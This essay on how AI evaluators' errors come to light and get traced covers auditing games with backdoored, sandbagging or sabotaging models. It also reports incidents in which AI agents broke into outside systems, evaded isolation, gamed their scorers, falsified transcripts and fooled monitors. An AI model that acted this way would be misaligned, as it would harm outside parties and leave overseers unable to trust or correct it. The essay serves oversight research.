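The best-known earlier case is OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator that the company at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. thezvi says the concern was highly reasonable at the time but considers the model harmless in hindsight. People could eventually check this warning because OpenAI later released the full model.

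Such checks are biased against whoever gave the warning. A developer is most likely to release a withheld model once it thinks the danger has passed, so well-founded warnings are less likely to be tested than weak ones. In both cases the developer itself decided to withhold the model, but an outside evaluator would have the same trouble proving its warning right.

### Reasons to expect faster exposure

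AI evaluators' errors may nevertheless come to light sooner than those of most gatekeepers. The fraud at PIP stayed hidden for about nine years, whereas the fault in Mythos 5 came out within seven weeks of its release. Two organisations found it separately within four days, and both published their findings within about a week. Fortune (2026) covered Anthropic's disclosure the next morning.

AI models also have an advantage over buildings and company accounts, because a developer that keeps a model can test it again. Anthropic's repeat of the speed-up test included models about a year old. Stored transcripts also let evaluators recheck their own work. After the summer's incidents, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its evaluations and found no evidence that any AI agents had hacked outsiders.

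Monitoring has improved as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks a model's action if the model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. With that system, someone would probably have known about the PyPI attack while it was happening.

How often errors came to light before this extra scrutiny is harder to judge. OpenAI's disclosure in July, a little like the collapse of Arthur Andersen, led people to search records they would otherwise have left alone. Anthropic's searches found four incidents that had not surfaced before. If ordinary scrutiny exposed half of such incidents, it would have only about a 6% chance of missing all four. That calculation treats the incidents as independent, but they shared a test provider and a configuration fault. The oldest was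 also only about six months old when the searches began, so some might have come out later anyway.

Stored transcripts are useful only if the people or programs reading them can recognise a problem. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

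Outside researchers are most useful for faults they can reproduce in the public version of a model. They may not see the unfiltered version or the developer's internal tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that even AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Public incident databases collect reports of harm and make patterns easier to spot, but somebody has to notice an incident and suspect an AI model before anyone can add the incident to a database.

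### How soon different hazards surface

Whether reputation can discipline an evaluator therefore depends on the hazard. The times in the third and fourth rows below come from Anthropic's cases. Those in the other rows are rough judgments based on who would notice the problem and whether they would have a reason to report it.

| Hazard | What would reveal it | Likely time to surface |
|---|---|---|
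| Jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) | Users try them as soon as the model is out | Days |
| Frequent faults in ordinary use, such as deleting files | The user sees the damage | Days or weeks |
| Reckless actions in rare conditions | A later test or a search of transcripts | Weeks to months |
| Underestimated abilities | Someone repeats the test | Up to about a year |
| Help with a secret crime or weapons programme | A criminal or intelligence investigation | Years, or never |
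| A one-off catastrophe | The catastrophe itself | Too late for a penalty to matter |

Even jailbreaks may take longer to appear as safeguards improve. Anthropic said Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. But people enjoy finding jailbreaks and can publish proof, so an evaluator that misses an easy one should expect to hear about it.

A missed hazard is less likely to come to light when a model is used for secret weapons work. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for its earlier models. In one exercise, it paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included plant disease specialists.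 If Anthropic's judgment was wrong, the people best placed to know would be those using the model to build a weapon, and they would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

In the inspection example, carelessness saved $200,000 a job but had an expected cost of $2 million if exposure was certain and immediate. Suppose the same figures apply to an evaluator of frontier models, and that people always trace an exposed error to the right evaluator. If 90% of missed jailbreaks surface at once, skimping on jailbreak tests has an expected cost of $1.8 million, far more than it saves. If 10% of missed rare-condition hazards surface, after two years and at an annual discount factor of 0.9, skimping on those tests has an expected cost of $162,000, which is less than it saves. Under the diligence condition, an evaluator concerned only with its reputation would therefore test carefully for jailbreaks and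 cut corners on the rare conditions.

A one-off catastrophe would come to light, and fear of a penalty can affect an evaluator's behaviour beforehand. But an evaluator can lose no more than its future business, however many people are harmed. Clients would also learn of the failure too late to avoid the harm by choosing a better evaluator. The evaluator's staff would have a strong reason to prevent a disaster that could kill them and their families, but that reason does not depend on reputation.

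## Whether a missed hazard can be traced to one evaluator

After a hazard is discovered in a released model, someone still has to work out which evaluator, if any, should have caught it. That was easy with Irregular because the developers named the company behind the faulty test environment. A wrong verdict on a model is harder to trace because many people contribute to the verdict. The system card that Anthropic published on 1 September 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is a typical example.

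### Who tested Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The main outside contributions to its assessments of weapons risk and automated AI research were as follows.

| Contributor | Contribution | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tested the model's ability to do AI research | Anthropic called the findings consistent with its own |
| Frontier Design Group | Worked on a biology planning exercise | Five biologists, each with an AI specialist, had 16 hours |
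| Chemistry and biology experts | Rated how much the model would help someone develop a weapon | Most used an earlier version without safeguards |
| SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Helped develop two long virology tasks | Anthropic ran them |
| SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Developed a set of virology questions | Anthropic ran them on updated software |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Worked on two tests of biological design | Anthropic used the final version |

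The outside evaluators' results fed into Anthropic's risk ratings and its decision to release the model, but Anthropic made both.

Suppose Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon, and it later turned out that it could. Readers would blame Anthropic but would struggle to find an evaluator to blame too. Two of the chemistry experts had rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero, but the card reports these ratings without names. Frontier Design Group had concluded that general biologists using the model largely made up for their lack of specialist knowledge, which sounds more like a warning than an approval.

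On the virology questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old software and 0.55 with the updated software, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old and 0.59 with the updated. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter. But if a misleadingly low score had mattered, the people who wrote the questions and the people who changed the software could have blamed each other.

The model also changes during testing. Anthropic evaluates several versions as training goes on, and an evaluator that tested an early version could say, perhaps correctly, that the hazard appeared later. The card is inconsistent about which version Anthropic used. It says that all the tests in its risk section used the final version, but later says that the human exercises and several automated scores came from an earlier one.

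Shared work can hide one member's carelessness, as in models of moral hazard in teams. Because the developer makes the final decision, it is the obvious one to blame, which draws attention away from the evaluators.

### Misses that a careful evaluator would also have made

An evaluator can miss a hazard through carelessness or because nobody could have found it under the same conditions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing those conditions.

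| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | See all the model's internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

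The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the three standards the code mentions: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

Testing time also varies, from none before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, some testers told reporters they were getting days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits.

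These limits make a missed hazard much weaker evidence that the evaluator was careless. Suppose that with good access a careful evaluator misses a certain hazard 10% of the time and a careless one misses it 50% of the time. A client who initially thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be careful or careless should, after learning of a miss, be 83% sure that the evaluator was careless. With only a few days and basic access, the careful evaluator might miss the hazard 80% of the time and the careless one 90%. The client should then be only 53% sure.

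Poor access also weakens the incentive to take care. In the diligence condition, *D* is the extra chance of a missed hazard that comes from careless work. In this example, poor access lowers *D* from 40 percentage points to 10, so care prevents fewer misses and is also harder to recognise.

Money limits testing in the same way. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test. Building it responsibly would have required buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An evaluator that leaves out such a test may be careless or unable to afford it.

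OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes avoidable errors by the evaluator from the limits of feasible testing. It treats an avoidable failure to draw out a model's abilities as a measurement failure. Under its guidance, if the evaluator has tested the model as far as is feasible and its score is still rising, the evaluator should report the score as a minimum. In an AISI hacking test, for example, raising the limit on the text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit.

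Under that rule, an evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens to save money would be at fault if further testing was feasible. To judge that, outsiders need to know what was feasible, which the developer often decides. It would also be unreasonable to blame an evaluator for missing a biological hazard if the developer only asked it about AI research.

### What an evaluator may publish

Some outside findings reach the public only through the developer's account. In the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic covers METR's testing in one sentence. It also reports that "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in a sealed test environment to read files outside it. Someone who read only the summary would not know whom to credit for that finding.

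METR also publishes its own reviews and states the terms on which it wrote them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their October review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

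Readers can learn from this statement that the reviewers had not checked Anthropic's report against its underlying records. It also protects the reviewers, because if Anthropic had left a hazard out of its report, they could fairly say they had no way of knowing. They would still be responsible if they failed to notice that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, and their three names are on the review. A precise statement of scope therefore reduces what people can blame an evaluator for, but makes the remaining errors easier to trace.

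A veto is a bigger obstacle. If a developer blocks a critical review and the evaluator cannot mention it, outsiders see neither the warning nor the good work behind it. There is no sign that Anthropic did this to METR, but a developer that blocked every critical review would have the same public record as one that had received only favourable reviews.

By November the terms had changed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether their findings depended on the removed material. They reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

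METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR chose the wrong one, outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The new terms make suppressed findings easier to detect than they were under the veto, but they help much less with detecting mistaken ones.

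The evidence available to METR also differs from one review to the next. In March 2026, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had an unredacted version of that report and other materials. People therefore need to know which review a mistake was in before deciding how much it counts against METR.

METR has made some of its judgments easier to trace than its agreements seem to require. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. Readers can therefore compare METR's first judgment with its later one.

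### Verdicts that fit any outcome

An evaluator's conclusion may be too vague for any later event to prove it wrong. Anthropic judged that, with Mythos 5.1 and its safeguards, the risk of a catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons was "low, but still not negligible". Either ten years without an attack or an attack next month would fit that judgment, since unlikely events sometimes happen. An evaluator that agreed with it would risk little of its own reputation.

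Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works with METR, therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking these claims and more producing evidence.

Evaluators' own conclusions can also be hard to refute. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was willing to disagree with a developer in public, but "plausible" would be hard to refute whatever the evidence showed.

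An evaluator's error is easier to trace when the evaluator gives a number. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research partly on the grounds that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports that estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, and objects to Anthropic's decision that its next model had not crossed the threshold either. If better data later showed that the true factor was 1.2, people could say how much METR had overestimated it.

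The same post criticizes Anthropic for not making clear how much worse its biology test results would have to be to cross the next threshold. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether an evaluator's results should have stopped a release.

Vague language is often honest, because the science is young and a firm verdict on weak evidence would mislead people. But a careless evaluator can write "low risk, with some uncertainty" after a day's work, which may be the same wording a careful one reaches after a month. This is Barnett's problem of certificates that buyers cannot tell apart.

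Leicht observed in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that evaluators rarely recommended for or against a release because they knew they had little say in it. Leicht suggested that they, or some neutral body, should turn test results into clear recommendations, so that outsiders could check whether anyone had raised a false alarm. Such recommendations would also expose missed hazards. But evaluators would be taking responsibility for decisions they do not control, and a cautious one might protect itself by advising against every release.

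### Who gets sued

Litigation could reveal who made an error when published reports leave that unclear, because courts can order the parties to hand over private documents. An outside evaluator faces that scrutiny as a defendant only if someone sues it.

Neither of two early American lawsuits over teenagers' deaths named an outside evaluator as a defendant. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, along with its founders and Google. In 2025 the parents of a boy in California sued OpenAI, its chief executive and a number of unnamed employees and investors. The California parents blamed OpenAI itself for hurried testing, alleging that it had squeezed months of safety testing into one week.

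Both cases were about conversations with vulnerable young users, while organisations such as METR mostly test for other dangers. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whom the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would sue. But an evaluator would usually be a poor target for a lawsuit, because it has no contract with the victims, seldom certifies that a model is safe and has far less money than the developer. TÜV Rheinland was more exposed to lawsuits because PIP legally needed a notified body's approval.

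### Whose opinion an evaluator depends on

Even if people could trace every error to an evaluator, the penalty would depend on who cared. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

A developer may value an evaluator that finds problems early enough to fix, but it may also value one that works fast, keeps secrets and never delays a release. When those qualities conflict, an evaluator could get more models to test by being easy to work with than by being good at catching hazards. Evaluators that follow this incentive would look reliable to their clients and might have very few public disputes.

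Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were held to the standards that apply to accountants.

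Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get employee-like access. It also set out Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, who should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Meeting the financial requirements would remove one reason to be lenient, but METR would still need Anthropic's permission to study its unreleased models.

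There is also evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Four months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

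That finding was awkward for Anthropic but useful, because the company could strengthen its monitors before a model defeated them. METR also softened the finding by adding that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes as well, so current models would find them very hard to beat. A finding that forced Anthropic to postpone a major release would be a harder test of the relationship.

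Developers do not always prefer reassuring results. Leicht points out that frightening findings about a model's abilities attract press attention and may suit a developer, since a dangerous ability is also impressive. Evaluators then have a reason to look for dramatic abilities and less reason to measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Pressure to please developers would therefore affect which hazards evaluators look for, as well as how gently they report them.

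### Judgment by other specialists

Defenders of reputation can reply that people can tell which evaluators are careful without waiting for a disaster. The field is small, and some reports name their authors. Other researchers can read the methods and form an opinion within days, and they may later decide whom to hire or fund. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish their evidence, it will be much easier to tell which of them are competent and hard-hitting. Developers would then have more trouble getting away with choosing friendly evaluators.

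Scrutiny by peers could be a much stronger incentive than waiting for failures, because peers can object to careless work even when it has missed nothing. In the inspection example, carelessness saved $200,000 a job but led to an extra missed hazard only 10% of the time, and that hazard then had to surface and be traced to the evaluator. If peers noticed one careless assessment in ten and the evaluator then lost $2 million in grants, the expected loss would equal the saving, although the penalty is a tenth of the $20 million in the inspection example.

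According to OpenAI's playbook, the first results of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Because METR's adjustment is public, other specialists can argue about whether it was right without waiting for the model to cause harm.

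But peers can judge only what they can see. Cotra says METR came fairly close to full transparency in its report on the Hugging Face break-in, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. The redactions in METR's November assessment removed much more. Peers may also share an evaluator's blind spots. Four outside organisations tested Mythos 5 without detecting how recklessly it could behave, and a reviewer who had not thought of the missing test would probably have approved of their methods.

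The people judging an evaluator's work may have their own interests. Other evaluators compete for access to the same models, so they have a reason to expose a rival's poor work, but also a reason not to offend the developer that hired the rival. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluations. A funder of both might be the first to drop a careless evaluator, to protect the field's reputation, or might prefer to deal with the problem quietly.

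Outsiders read the reports closely. Within a week of METR's November assessment, Mowshowitz had cited its estimate as evidence against Anthropic's decision about its newest model. He directed his criticism at Anthropic, which had made the decision.

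## Ways to make evaluators' errors visible and traceable

Several proposals would go beyond peer scrutiny by deliberately producing evidence about evaluators' errors, so that people could find and trace an error even if the model never harmed anyone.

### Back-checks by a second team

Back-checking a random sample of an evaluator's work can expose a missed hazard before it causes a failure. The organisers know whose work they sampled, so they can easily trace the error. Environmental auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully under a scheme that included back-checks of 20% of their readings.

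A smaller sample might be enough. In the inspection example, a careless gatekeeper ended up about $69,000 ahead on each job. Suppose a second team finds half of the hazards the gatekeeper missed, and each discovery immediately costs the gatekeeper $20 million in future business. Back-checking a little over 7% of jobs would then make it worthwhile to be careful.

That calculation assumes clients punish an error that did no harm as severely as one that did. People who judged a fictional space mission forgave a manager who had been lucky, so clients might be lenient too. If each error found by a back-check cost the evaluator only $2 million, care would be unprofitable even if the second team rechecked every job. Finding an error early could also spare the evaluator the larger loss from a public failure. The Gujarat scheme avoided this problem by paying auditors for accuracy.

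The second team may also miss the same hazards as the first. A fifth outside organisation testing Claude Mythos 5 with methods like those of the first four would probably have done no better. If the second team finds only one in 20 of the hazards the first missed, it has to recheck about 74% of jobs instead of 7%. Choosing a team with different methods or better access may therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

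When the two teams disagree, somebody has to work out which is right. An engineer in Gujarat could take another reading at the same chimney, but two AI evaluators might get different results because they had different access or tested different versions of the model. A developer could prevent some of these disputes by storing the exact version that the first team tested. It would also have to give the second team time to test, and evaluators already complain of having only days before a release. Checking after the release would be easier, but the public would already have the model by then.

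The sample should include warnings as well as approvals. If a developer shelves a model because of a warning, a second team can still test the stored copy to check the warning's claims about the model's abilities.

AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and interviewed key employees. But a back-check works largely because nobody knows in advance which jobs the second team will pick, and Anthropic chose both the report and the reviewer. Reading the internal review may also have drawn METR towards that review's conclusions.

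### Planted hazards

Organisers who plant a hazard themselves know the right answer, so they don't have to decide between two teams. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got fake bombs and banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. After ABC News reported the results, the government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency, although nobody had been hurt. Passengers cannot choose their screeners, so the case shows only that an employer may react to a harmless failure.

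To test evaluators of AI models, organisers train a flaw into a model and ask the evaluators to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model worked out what it was doing. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

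Later exercises used more models and gave AI agents some or all of the work. The agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They had an agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools, then make ten guesses about what was wrong. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous rule because an evaluator that made ten accusations about every model would raise many false alarms.

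*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during a test. One group trained two models to do badly unless the question contained a secret password. It also gave three harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages, so that they would look suspicious, which made the task harder. A second group of three or four people then had 160 hours of working time to identify the sandbaggers. It wrongly accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

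Given another 80 hours and the ability to retrain the models, the group found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved harmless models too.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A researcher who normally does these audits sorted all five correctly within two hours. The AI agent that helped had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its overall report clearly identified only one saboteur. It had usually recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the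 transcripts with the most worrying scores.

| Exercise | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams | Three found the hidden objective |
| Anthropic | An AI agent | Found 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent | Classified all 5 models correctly |
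| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent | Succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool |

These results depend heavily on how well the organisers hid the flaws. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to conceal anything, while Taylor and colleagues' organisers set out to fool the searchers. The samples are also small. Someone guessing by coin toss on Taylor and colleagues' five models would get at most one right 19% of the time. A success rate from these tests is therefore weak evidence of how many real hazards an evaluator would find.

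A test with planted flaws could still show which of two evaluators is better, if both examine the same models. If one finds 58% of planted flaws and the other 35.5%, a client that has no idea which one it is dealing with would need results from about 28 planted models, on average, to be 95% sure. The insurer in the earlier example needed 2,179 clean approvals when people traced only 9% of disasters to the evaluator. The two examples assume different gaps in quality, but clients also learn faster from planted models because every one produces an informative result.

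Evaluators could learn to find planted flaws without getting better at finding real ones. In Sheshadri and colleagues' exercise, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with documents that described their behaviour. It helped only modestly on models trained with example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. An evaluator that had practised on the easier models could look excellent and still miss the flaws in most of the others.

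Auditors have cheated on similar checks. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after its staff obtained a regulator's confidential plans for inspecting its audits and the firm altered past audit work. Organisers can reduce this risk by changing the flaws and including the planted models in ordinary jobs without warning. However, they need the developer's help to make a planted model look like a real one.

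Evaluators might also flag every model to avoid an embarrassing miss. Including harmless models and scoring false alarms would discourage this. If taking part is voluntary, evaluators that expect to do badly may stay away, and even good ones may refuse if clients treat a single miss as proof of incompetence. Publishing results only after several rounds would be fairer to good evaluators.

Organisers also cannot plant a hazard that nobody has imagined. Anthropic, for example, would have had no reason to plant a flaw like the one in Mythos 5, which appeared under conditions the company had never tested.

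### Predictions that can be scored

If an evaluator replaces "low risk" with a probability and a date, people can score the prediction later. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a simple way to do this in 1950. If the forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

*(p − o)²*

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, the researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Taking the least favourable figures, 97% and 50%, the average score is

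*(3 × 0.03² + 2 × 0.5²) / 5 ≈ 0.10*

Someone who knew only that three of the five were saboteurs, and therefore gave each a 60% chance, would have scored 0.24.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an evaluator privately believes that the probability is *q* but announces *p*, its expected score is

*(p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

Only the first term depends on the probability the evaluator announces, and that term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that another team will get a model to complete a dangerous task within six months. If it says 2% to please the developer, its expected score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.19. Clients would need many predictions to notice such a small difference.

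The score is almost useless for rare catastrophes. If an evaluator believes that the chance of a disaster is 1% but announces 0.1%, its expected score gets worse by only 0.00008. It would be more useful to score evaluators on predictions of more frequent events that bear on the same danger, such as whether users will break a safeguard within a month or how much a model's test results will improve when someone repeats the test with better tools.

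People can score predictions about later tests even after a developer has heeded a warning, provided it lets another team test the stored model.

Someone other than the evaluator should choose the questions, since an evaluator could otherwise improve its average score by picking questions with nearly certain answers. The score still depends on how hard the questions are, so clients should compare only evaluators that answered the same ones. Evaluators can also copy each other's forecasts unless they all have to submit them before seeing anyone else's.

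### Incident reports and outside investigations

The search of stored transcripts that exposed Irregular's error began only after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that people know about that summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. That claim is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team had noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic's incidents better, because neither of the first two victims Anthropic contacted had noticed anything.

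The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill to regulate the most advanced models, would require developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model or loss of control over one, to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. But the 72 hours would start only once the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, so the deadline would not have helped during the seven months when nobody had noticed Anthropic's January incident. The bill would not require outside evaluators to report such incidents.

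The reports would also be confidential, and Congress and the president would receive only anonymised totals once a year. Officials might therefore know that an evaluator had made a serious error while its clients did not. Confidentiality would probably make developers more willing to report minor incidents but weaken the reputational penalty.

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would ask what motivated the model and how training produced that motive. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct the investigations or at least review them.

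#### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI allowed such an inquiry soon afterwards. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and began looking for ways to trick the program that would score them. About 700 eventually joined the attack, apparently to find out how the scoring worked.

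The investigators were supposed to make only one visit. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was an agent's name. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, their report would have contained that mistake.

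The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but anyone who uses stored transcripts to judge an evaluator needs a separate record that the model cannot change. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

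The inquiry revealed much more about what the agents had done than about who should have prevented it. Its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, as well as the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's computers. It showed that the agents got around their isolation, but not whether a particular person or team had been careless in setting it up.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the models' private reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. One reader commented on the LessWrong version, blaming OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted access and editorial independence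 like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

METR wrote that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this worry had affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its main conclusions. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would remove much of this pressure, but staff who expected blame might then be less candid.

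#### METR's wider access at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). At OpenAI, the investigators had depended on the company to assemble the data and had to ask for more when they noticed gaps. People who can search a company's systems themselves may find records that nobody thought to give them.

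Wider access also makes METR easier to hold responsible, because it can less often excuse a missed hazard by saying it never saw the relevant evidence. But outsiders still need to see what METR saw, and Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment largely prevented that. Anthropic also gave this access voluntarily, so METR could worry about staying welcome, a concern that affected its work at OpenAI.

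### An inspector for the evaluators

An oversight body could organise back-checks and planted hazards without asking evaluators or developers for permission each time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with government-approved standards that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They also want AI companies, insurers and others to pay for published assessments of audit quality. Some of the paper's many co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which such a body might oversee, so they know the work well but also have an interest in how strict the rules are.

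The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse to inspect auditors' work. Some countries did not let the board inspect their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter.

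#### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give similar powers to a new official in the Department of Commerce, who would license independent verifiers. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a verifier to assess whether it was controlling catastrophic risks, and the verifier would have to report at least every six months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, estimates that this requirement would cover roughly five companies.

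A senior person at the verifier would have to sign each report, and the report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access. If the verifier hired specialists for part of the work, it would remain responsible for the whole assessment. These rules would reduce diffuse causation, because people would know in advance whom to blame for an error. The official could also order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which would amount to a back-check if a different verifier did it.

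The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require the official to revoke a verifier's licence after finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan for its assessments was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departed from that plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
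- It had failed to meet its other obligations as a verifier.
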